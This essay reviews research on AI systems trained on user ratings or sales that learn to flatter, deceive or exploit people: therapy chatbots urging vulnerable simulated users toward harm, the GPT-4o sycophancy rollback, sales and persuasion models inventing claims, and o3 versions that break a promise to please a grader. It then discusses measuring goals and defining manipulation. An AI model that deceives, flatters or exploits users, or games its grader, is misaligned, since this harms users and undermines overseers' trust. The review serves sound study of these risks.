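The researchers also mixed in examples from two public collections of safe and unsafe replies. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they had little effect on the model's harmful behavior in therapy conversations. They did improve its scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

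Published tests for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, were poor at detecting the harm. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of the users in training were exploitable, the therapy model's scores did not differ from the original's. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger such narrow behaviour. A developer can look for the behaviour in the training conversations, but outsiders usually don't have them.

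Letting the model reason in writing before it replied almost never stopped it from giving harmful advice, which it usually justified as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence about what, if anything, the model intends.

### Whether the simulated ratings built in the result

The researchers told the simulated users what to like, so their findings may only reflect those instructions. Many real people struggling with an addiction would value a chatbot that talked them out of a relapse. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, since real booking software doesn't fail every time and people who take a harmful risk don't reliably come back happier with the chatbot.

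They reply that they were trying to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Given the 2 per cent result, only a small minority of real users would have to give such ratings for it to emerge. That seems plausible, because people like having their views confirmed, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human approval made models better at misleading real people who were checking answers to factual and programming questions.

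This is a good answer to the charge that the experiment is irrelevant, but it doesn't show how large the real problem is. The simulated users rated every reply by a consistent rule, whereas many real users never rate replies, and others rate them for reasons unrelated to the advice. A weak signal from 2 per cent of users might get lost in such data, or it might survive because a large company can collect far more ratings than the researchers did.

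### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has since had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

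OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

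Before the release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour found no problems, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The users' approval was unlikely to expose the fault, because people who test a sycophantic model will tend to like it.

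The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) cites, accused the company of "optimizing for engagement", but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that anyone there wanted a flattering model.

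Newer models still show some sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, found it in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought such guidance from the company's chatbot, Claude. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25 per cent) and spirituality (38 per cent), another case in which an average hides where a problem is concentrated. These figures don't show how much of the sycophancy came from training on user approval.

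### Models that compete for customers

A model can be rewarded for making a sale as well as for winning a user's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less truthful, even when its instructions tell it to stick to the facts. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and descriptions of real electronics sold on Amazon. The model wrote two sales pitches for each product, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with different biographies, who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

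Researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new products. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the models' sales pitches with the product descriptions and flagged any pitch that misrepresented the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention the material.

| Model and training | Contests won against the original model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
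|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows of this table, the first and the second. The 14.0 per cent rise is relative, and amounts to three or four more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each model's pitches three times, flagging 18, 26 and 26 from the original Llama model and 28, 26 and 26 from the trained one, so the difference could easily be noise in the checking. Qwen's misleading pitches increased more clearly, but it sold hardly anything extra, which makes it difficult to argue that higher sales required the deception.

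El and Zou found stronger support when they repeated the test with simulated customers described only by facts such as age, education and income. The Llama model that also learned from comments won 57.1 per cent of its contests, and its share of misleading pitches rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent. All three checks after training gave a higher share than any of the three before it. The share rose in all eight combinations of audience, model and training method. This is reasonable evidence of a small increase, at least in simulation.

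El and Zou ran similar experiments with election messages and social media posts, and the results were less consistent. With the first audience, the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66 to as much as 4.79 per cent, while Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent after the same training. With the second audience, disinformation in election messages didn't change on average.

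Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, picking them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the trained model's result with simulated customers. A seller could therefore improve its pitches without first testing them on the public. However, the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and a customer who received a case in the wrong material might return it and complain.

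### Replications and contrary results from 2026

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they rewarded models almost entirely for persuasion. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could count the claims a model invented.

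When they faced a stubborn juror, the models invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller model raised the juror's probability of convicting by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterward. Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward did not depend on whether the models used good arguments or invented facts. After training, the models made more false claims even in a task they had not been trained on, in which they played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house.

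Written guidance on which tactics to avoid helped at first but became less effective during training, even though the models' reasoning referred to the rules. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better and cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but the models then became only moderately more persuasive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bargaining: agents trained only to maximise their own gains became more deceptive, although the reward did not refer to deception.

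Other results suggest that training does not always produce this outcome. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of training towards business goals raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This run was half as long as the courtroom training, so a longer one might have had a clearer effect. Training towards honesty, with a different method, made the model lie less often.

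The closest replication of the user-feedback experiments, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), found that the risk depends on both the model and the situation. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in the therapy, advice and politics settings, where half of the simulated users were exploitable. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84 between model size and exploitation) but more in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

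To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like therapy talk. Telling the models that they were therapists was enough to remove the link between larger size and more exploitation. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing subtle signs that someone wants approval. When the researchers also removed those signs from the users' messages, the results came close to those for therapy talk.

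Safety training gave some protection against exploitation in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this partly to their training method, which compares five replies to the same message and so mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. Williams and colleagues instead picked the best and worst conversations from a batch of 160, so a rare harmful reply that was rated highly was more likely to enter the training data.

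These experiments again used simulated users and small models, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy. But they give developers a reason not to rely on checks made before training. Three of the Qwen models showed no sign of exploiting anyone at the start of therapy talk, yet one of them ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family. Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers examined also failed to predict which models would become harmful. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted harm well in the advice setting but not in therapy talk.

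## Whether such a system has goals, and which ones

After training on user approval, the language models in these experiments encouraged harmful habits and hid dangers, although nobody had told them to. Whether it is useful to say that such a model wants approval, or that a video feed wants clicks, depends on what the speaker means by a goal.

### Four meanings of "goal"

Suppose Ana asks a shop's chatbot for running headphones. The developer trained the chatbot's model on users' ratings of its replies. The shop has instructed it to get customers to choose a sponsored pair, which is heavy and tends to slip off. The shop's owners want years of profit, so they need customers to come back. In practice, the chatbot agrees with whatever the customer already seems to favour.

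| What "goal" can mean | In this example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The number that training maximises | Users' ratings | The developer's training code |
| The pattern that the learned policy follows when conditions change | Agreeing with the customer | Experiments on the chatbot |
| The instruction at deployment | Selling the sponsored pair | The shop's written instructions |
| The firm's purpose | Profit over many years | The owners' documents and decisions |

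If Ana already likes the sponsored pair when she arrives, the chatbot agrees with her, she gives it a thumbs-up and the shop makes a sale. This conversation fits all four goals, at least until she goes running and may find that the pair doesn't suit her. If she says she would rather have a cheap clip-on pair, the chatbot agrees again. This goes against its instruction, although the owners may gain because she is less likely to return the clip-on pair. If she asks the chatbot to argue against her choice and it still agrees with her, she gives it a thumbs-down, so its behaviour no longer serves even the number it was trained to increase.

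Researchers have seen this kind of gap in much simpler systems. One well-known game-playing program was rewarded in training for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right instead. Both policies earned the same reward as long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level.

### Whether reward becomes the aim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not try to get as much reward as possible, though many descriptions assume that it does. Reward changes a network so that the calculations that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the calculations the robot used to recognise rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. Those calculations need not include anything about reward.

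Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. To qualify, the rubbish robot would have to prefer pressing its own reward button to tidying the room. Turner doesn't expect training to produce this preference by default, because training can't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot has never acted on them.

Turner argues that when training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target in a game is the only red object, a program that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main aim.

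Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one of trying to do the task, so training will tend to select it. The two policies receive equal reward only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which it rarely does. For example, a chatbot trained on ratings can nearly always do slightly better by predicting what the rater will like than by working out what is true. Christiano also thought the comparison with humans was weak evidence, because many things besides learning from reward shape what people want.

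Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this disagreement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. They then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

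| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. The researchers found a similar trend in coding tasks, where the documents described harmless preferences, such as one style of loop over another. On average, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, while their responses to users' and developers' preferences changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

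When a prompt states the grader's preference, capable models sometimes recognise the statement as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues avoided some of this problem by not stating the preference in the prompt. However, the o3 versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product that customers used. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else.

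It isn't a direct test of Turner's claim either, because the late version broke its promise to finish the task, and a program aimed only at finishing would do the same. But such a program's behaviour wouldn't have changed so much after reading different documents about the grader. For language models, these results fit Christiano's prediction better than Turner's, probably because the models learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen reasoning about them. Turner noted in 2022 that the essay had not analysed such systems. The argument is more convincing for a video ranker, which has no information about how engineers trained it.

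Ana's shopping app is a different case. It pursues predicted profit, not actual profit, because engineers wrote that rule into its code. If the model's predictions are wrong, the app will keep choosing items that earn less.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do, even if we haven't settled what goes on inside it. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in the chip or reading the code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. Assuming that a rock in a pipe wants to stop the water doesn't improve our predictions about the rock, so we have no reason to attribute that goal to it.

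MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a candidate goal, such as clicks, predicts a system's choices. They model systems that pursue the goal with different degrees of reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting model predicts the real system's choices than random guessing does.

Suppose a recommender repeatedly chooses between two items, one of which is more likely to get a click. For a system that pursues clicks, the method assumes

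P(picks the more clickable item) = 1/(1 + e^−βd)

where d is the difference in expected clicks between the items and β measures how reliably the system acts on that difference. If β is 0, the system tosses a coin, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the more clickable item. The score for goal-directedness is

score = average of [ln P(the choice it made) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and β takes whatever value gives the highest score. If the recommender picks the more clickable item 80 per cent of the time, the best β gives a probability of 0.8, and the score is

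0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| How often it picks the more clickable item | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues get the same 0.19 for a mouse that heads towards cheese 80 per cent of the time. The score measures how much evidence the choices provide. If the recommender picks the more clickable item in 16 of 20 choices, a system that picks it 80 per cent of the time is 47 times as likely to produce that record as one that tosses a coin.

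The score in the last row makes sense because never picking the more clickable item is as unlikely to happen by accident as always picking it. The method allows a minus sign on such scores to distinguish avoiding clicks from seeking them.

A low score doesn't prove that a system lacks the goal. A recommender might always show the item it predicts will get more clicks, yet score only 0.02 because its predictions are right just 60 per cent of the time. A system's behaviour also provides little evidence of a goal that is easy to achieve. In one simulation, an agent that took the best possible route around a small grid scored 37.8, summed over many moves, when the goal was a single square, but 18.9 when the goal area was four squares long. For the same reason, we can learn little about whether a feed pursues clicks if almost every post would get one.

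### When two goals predict the same choices

Suppose the more clickable item in each pair is also the one that makes the user more anxious. The recommender still picks it 80 per cent of the time. "Get clicks" and "make the user anxious" predict those choices equally well, each with a score of 0.19, because both goals rank the items in the same order. More data of the same kind, even from a million users, wouldn't distinguish between the two goals.

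Pairs in which the two goals favour different items would help tell the goals apart. Suppose that in half of the pairs the less clickable item is the one that makes people anxious, and the recommender still picks the more clickable one 80 per cent of the time. "Get clicks" still scores 0.19. The recommender now picks the item that causes anxiety in 80 per cent of one half and 20 per cent of the other, or 50 per cent overall. If the effects on anxiety are about equally large in every pair, "make the user anxious" scores 0.

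This works for a recommender that considers only the immediate click. One that plans ahead may get clicks by changing the user, so the two goals can't be separated by finding pairs in which they conflict. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for pursuing that variable as for pursuing the outcome. Suppose today's post can affect whether Ana clicks tomorrow only by changing her tastes. Then a feed that chooses today's post to get tomorrow's click will score at least as high for targeting her tastes as for targeting the click.

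The researchers use recommenders as an example of a system that an observer may suspect is influencing users' preferences without knowing in which direction. Their method can search over every possible goal concerning those preferences and report the one that fits best. This could reveal a pattern nobody had thought of, but it wouldn't show whether the change in preferences was a reason for the system's choices or a side effect of them.

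### Training the system again in a world where it can't change people

A better test is whether the same training would have produced the same policy if recommendations could not change users. Engineers would train one copy of the system in a world where recommendations affect people's tastes and another in a world where tastes stay fixed. They would then give both copies the same people with the same histories and check whether the copies ever make different recommendations.

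For example, Ana is less likely to click on an alarming video than on a recipe today, but seeing the video can make her more likely to click tomorrow.

| Training world | Clicks over two days, recipe first | Clicks over two days, video first | Choice of a myopic system | Choice of a two-day system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The video can change her tastes | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | Recipe | Video |
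| Her tastes are fixed | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | Recipe | Recipe |

The two-day system shows the video only in the world where the video can change her tastes, so this effect must be a reason for the choice. The myopic system makes the same choice in both worlds, so although it may still change what people want, those changes aren't why it makes that choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison to define when a recommender exploits user tampering.

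The comparison has to use the same people in the same state. If a feed has already made Ana keener on running, even a myopic system will learn to show her more running posts than it would in a world where tastes are fixed. That difference comes from her changed tastes and doesn't show that the system set out to change them. Training also involves chance, so two copies trained in identical worlds can differ. A fair test would train several copies in each world and check whether copies from different worlds differ more than copies from the same world.

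A test that holds people's tastes fixed can also miss a system's reliance on changing them. Suppose the alarming video has a 25 per cent chance of a click today. The two-day system then shows it in both worlds, because 0.25 + 0.3 is still more than 0.5. But if the video put her off and lowered tomorrow's chance to 10 per cent, the total would be 0.35 and the system would switch to the recipe, which shows that its training takes account of how the video affects her. The test should therefore try several effects on users, including reversed ones.

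*Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses comparisons of this kind to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A finished thermostat doesn't qualify either, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room.

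The same holds for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once engineers stop training a policy, it generally can't adapt to new consequences, so on this definition the agent is the training process. If a shop retrains its model every few days, the model is fixed between retrainings, but the shop's whole operation, including its logs, retraining and engineers, will adapt if customers start responding differently.

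*Discovering Agents* also proposes a way to tell a system's ends from its means. Suppose a feed adapts to how its posts change Ana's tastes. Engineers could retrain it in a setting where her tastes still change but no longer affect what she clicks. If the feed stops adapting to those changes, they mattered only as a means to clicks, but if it still adapts, it pursues them for their own sake.

The answer depends on what the analyst includes. If a model of the feed includes Ana's tastes but not her clicks, the procedure will label her tastes as the goal. The definition also gives only a yes or a no, while MacDermott and colleagues' score measures degrees and is easier to compute. They criticise the earlier paper because drawing the same situation in two equivalent ways can change whether its procedure finds an agent. But they concede that their own score describes behaviour only under the conditions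 tested. They suggest that changing those conditions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the data, as with the coin and running to the right.

### Looking for goals inside a model

When behaviour is ambiguous, a network's internal calculations may help show whether it has goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained some copies of a small language model with feedback on every word fragment of a text and others with feedback on only one or ten. They used rare feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness because they expect it to favour policies that look further ahead. A second program learned to use the copies' *activations*, the numbers inside a network as it runs, to tell them apart, and it still could when the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that a style of training can leave a recognisable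 trace, but not whether the trace is a goal or which goal it might be.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed attempt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through small text mazes one step at a time. They then used small programs called *probes* to try to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations.

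The probes identified what was in each square about 70 per cent of the time. They located both the model and the goal with an average error of less than two squares, even in the largest mazes, but were much worse at finding walls. The model therefore seems to contain a rough map of the maze that includes the goal.

This map also helps explain some of its mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze the probes reconstructed. Some of these matches must be luck, since only four moves are possible. Even so, the result suggests that a model can pursue a goal and fail because its map of its surroundings is wrong. A score based only on behaviour would count that failure against the model.

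In another test, the researchers put a useless key in a maze that had no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of attempts but picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behaviour reflected both the instruction to reach the goal and a habit from training. A chatbot that a shop tells to sell one product could likewise act partly on habits from training.

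The probes show that the model contains information about the goal, but not that it uses that information. To test for use, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a maze where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They conclude that a causal link between the map and the moves is still an open question. The goal that the probes located had also been given to the model in the prompt. Finding an unstated goal, such as keeping a customer talking, would be considerably harder.

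### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively by studying either behaviour or a network's internals. They think a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of their arguments is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now or simply not to be hungry. A feed's goal might similarly be clicks, clicks in this session, minutes watched or advertising revenue. Each description could be made more specific still. The problem seems impossible to remove completely, since there will always be some untested situation in which two descriptions predict different behaviour.

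They also argue that the methods fail when several agents respond to one another. If two mice chase the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too complex to carry out. Ana's shop competes with other shops, sellers rewrite their descriptions to suit its ranking, and customers learn to ignore some of its tricks. A measure that treats these groups as fixed will leave out how they respond to the shop.

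A third argument is that very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and tested whether another program could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They also point out that a goal can lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse looks for something yellow without any internal representation of cheese.

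On this reading of Dennett, if attributing a goal to a system is justified only by its usefulness for prediction, then two different attributions can be equally good, and no one can determine by measurement which goal is really inside the system.

This is a strong argument against reporting that a feed has one true goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of it. They say that their score depends heavily on which variables the analyst chooses. They also say that almost any fixed policy looks perfectly directed at its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

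But a measurement can be objective even if it depends on which question is asked. A train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures it from the platform gets the same result. Similarly, everyone who agrees on the candidate goal and the record of choices will calculate 0.19. The retraining test leaves even less to interpretation, because it only checks whether the two sets of copies make different choices. People who disagree about the feed's real goal can still agree that it showed Ana the alarming video because the video would change her.

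The experiment with small networks is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a model. It covered two artificial tasks and used only raw weights, which can be arranged in many ways that do exactly the same thing. Arghal and colleagues examined activations while the model was running and did find information about where it was going.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend running systems in realistic simulations to see what they do. The retraining test is one such simulation. They also acknowledge that a simulation that is realistic today may not be next year, because people and their uses of AI keep changing.

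### A click ranker, a long-horizon feed and a sales chatbot

These tests give different answers for the three kinds of system that earlier experiments studied.

A *click ranker* that always shows the item with the highest predicted chance of a click gets the maximum score for pursuing predicted clicks, as expected, because engineers wrote that rule. Its score for pursuing real clicks depends on how accurate its predictions are. If engineers retrained it in a world where people's tastes were fixed, it would make the same choices for the same people, so any change it causes in their tastes is a side effect.

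The answer may differ for a company that tests several click rankers and keeps the one that retains the most users, much like the selection in Krueger and colleagues' game. If the app couldn't change people, the company might have kept a different ranker. If so, the selection process would depend on changing users, even though no single ranker does.

A *long-horizon feed* is more likely to rely on changing people. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the feed polarised users first, which led to more clicks later. In the rough calculation for a strong left-wing user, starting with ten right-wing posts raised the total over 30 posts from 12 clicks to 16. If posts could not polarise anyone, starting that way would lower the total to 9, with 1 click from the ten right-wing posts and 8 from the other 20. Training a feed under those conditions would therefore not favour showing the right-wing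 posts to a user already identified as strongly left-wing.

A platform could apply the retraining test to a real feed by simulating its users from its logs, then training one copy of the feed on simulated users whose tastes change and another on ones whose tastes stay fixed. The result would be only as reliable as the simulation. The published tests at Pinterest and Kuaishou do not show whether those systems learned to change people's tastes.

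A *chatbot told to sell* is easier to test because its instruction can be changed quickly. The e-book experiments ran a similar test, in which software marked books at random and the chatbots promoted them. Customers chose those books far more often when the chatbots were instructed to persuade. This is good evidence that the chatbots' behaviour followed the instruction, whatever score their developers had used to train them.

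A language model can also respond to new information without further training. A finished click ranker can't learn that clicks have become harmful until engineers retrain it, but anyone can tell a chatbot that its actions now have different consequences. A chatbot that changed its behaviour accordingly would itself count as an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents*.

This suggests two further experiments on the e-book shop. Researchers could tell the chatbot that a customer's choice is already final and see whether it still adds warnings only to the rival books. If the warnings disappeared, that would be evidence that it used them to influence the choice. Researchers could also tell it that the shop earns money only on books that customers finish. A chatbot that pursued the shop's profit would start recommending books that suited the customer, while one that followed the literal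 instruction would keep promoting the sponsored book. In both experiments, the model might recognise the new information as a test, a problem that Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid.

None of this would show what the shop's owners want. They may have asked for more sales without knowing that the chatbot would increase sales by criticizing rival books. To find out what the owners want, investigators need evidence about people, such as internal messages and what the owners did after reading the conversations.

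## Whether manipulation requires intent, in philosophy and in law

Investigators who examine a shop's messages and decisions may find that nobody there wanted its software to exploit customers. A short argument then seems to show that the software did not manipulate anyone:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to manipulate.
2. A ranking system has no intentions.
3. So a ranking system cannot manipulate anyone.

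Suppose Ana's app now ranks products by predicted clicks, and she has a miserable week. She opens the app after midnight, scrolls quickly and keeps returning to the same pages. The app has no data on her mood, but customers who behave like this are unusually likely to click on expensive treats, so it puts a £90 blanket at the top of her screen. She ignores such things on ordinary evenings, but tonight she buys it, and by the weekend she regrets it. The engineers set out to predict clicks, and none of them thought about mood.

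The second premise is hard to deny in this case, so the dispute is mainly about the first. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a definition of intent for AI that Henry Ashton, one of its authors, modelled on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The ranker might meet these conditions for the click, which it predicts and its logs later record, but it can't meet them for exploiting a low mood, because it can't observe one.

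### The case for requiring an intention

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. They argue for covertness and mostly take the intention for granted, but their account of the harm gives some support to both. They compare a manipulated person to a puppet, because somebody else has presumed to decide how and why she should act, and they say she feels played when she finds out. A wet evening might also put Ana in the mood to shop without her noticing, but nobody has decided how she should act. In one of their examples, somebody must have chosen to show a psychiatrist's advertisements to people suspected of having depression only at the hours when they are thought to feel worst.

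An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) suggests that intention makes a moral difference. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The entry uses the case against people who defend nudges on the ground that some influence is unavoidable. The case shows that Jones deserves blame that a passenger who did the same by accident wouldn't. But a shove can also be accidental, so the example doesn't settle whether manipulation has to be intentional.

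Other examples count against requiring a conscious plan. Young children can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated intentions. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Someone who keeps the first premise can deny that Joan is manipulative, or say that her intention is unconscious. But Joan and the children have minds and want things, so these examples are weak evidence about a ranking algorithm.

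### Three weaker requirements

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". A salesman who will say whatever closes the sale fits this description, even if he never plans to say anything false.

If the ranker has no aims, it does not fit this account. The shop wants Ana to click, so it has an aim, and whether it was reckless depends on what its staff knew. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and engineers who never thought about mood did not knowingly risk exploiting it. One could reply that they knew the ranker would use any pattern that predicted clicks, and that some of those patterns were bound to reflect weaknesses. This reply is strong against a large company with its own research team, but less convincing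 against a small shop that rents its ranking software.

Michael Klenk of Delft University of Technology asks for even less. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), a manipulator

- aims for someone to do, think or feel something by means of a certain method, and
- disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons she has for doing so.

The second condition concerns the method. A car salesman may sincerely believe that a customer needs the car, but he manipulates her if he would have chosen the same pitch even if it did nothing to show her why. The shop's ranking meets this condition because the score doesn't depend on whether the display helps Ana see why she might want a blanket. The first condition still requires an aim. Klenk leaves open whether software can itself be a manipulator, but the shop aims for clicks and uses the ranking to get them. By this definition,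 the shop manipulates Ana even if nobody there foresaw how the ranking would affect her.

It also manipulates her when the same ranker shows her the running shoes she came for. Klenk intends the definition to be morally neutral and suspects that manipulation is often acceptable, as when parents steer small children who can't yet grasp the reasons. But a regulator would then need a second theory to distinguish showing her the blanket from showing her the shoes. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

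Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson reject the first premise. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. The algorithm learns to show extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this, yet the algorithm seems to manipulate people.

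Dropping intention without replacing it would make the definition too broad. Pepp and colleagues give the example of Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling the former partner he used to drink with and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him. They therefore propose two conditions: the behaviour tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and it exists partly because of this tendency. The second condition excludes the stranger, whose appearance has nothing to do with its effect on Daniel, but covers the propaganda, which is on the screen partly because of its effect on viewers.

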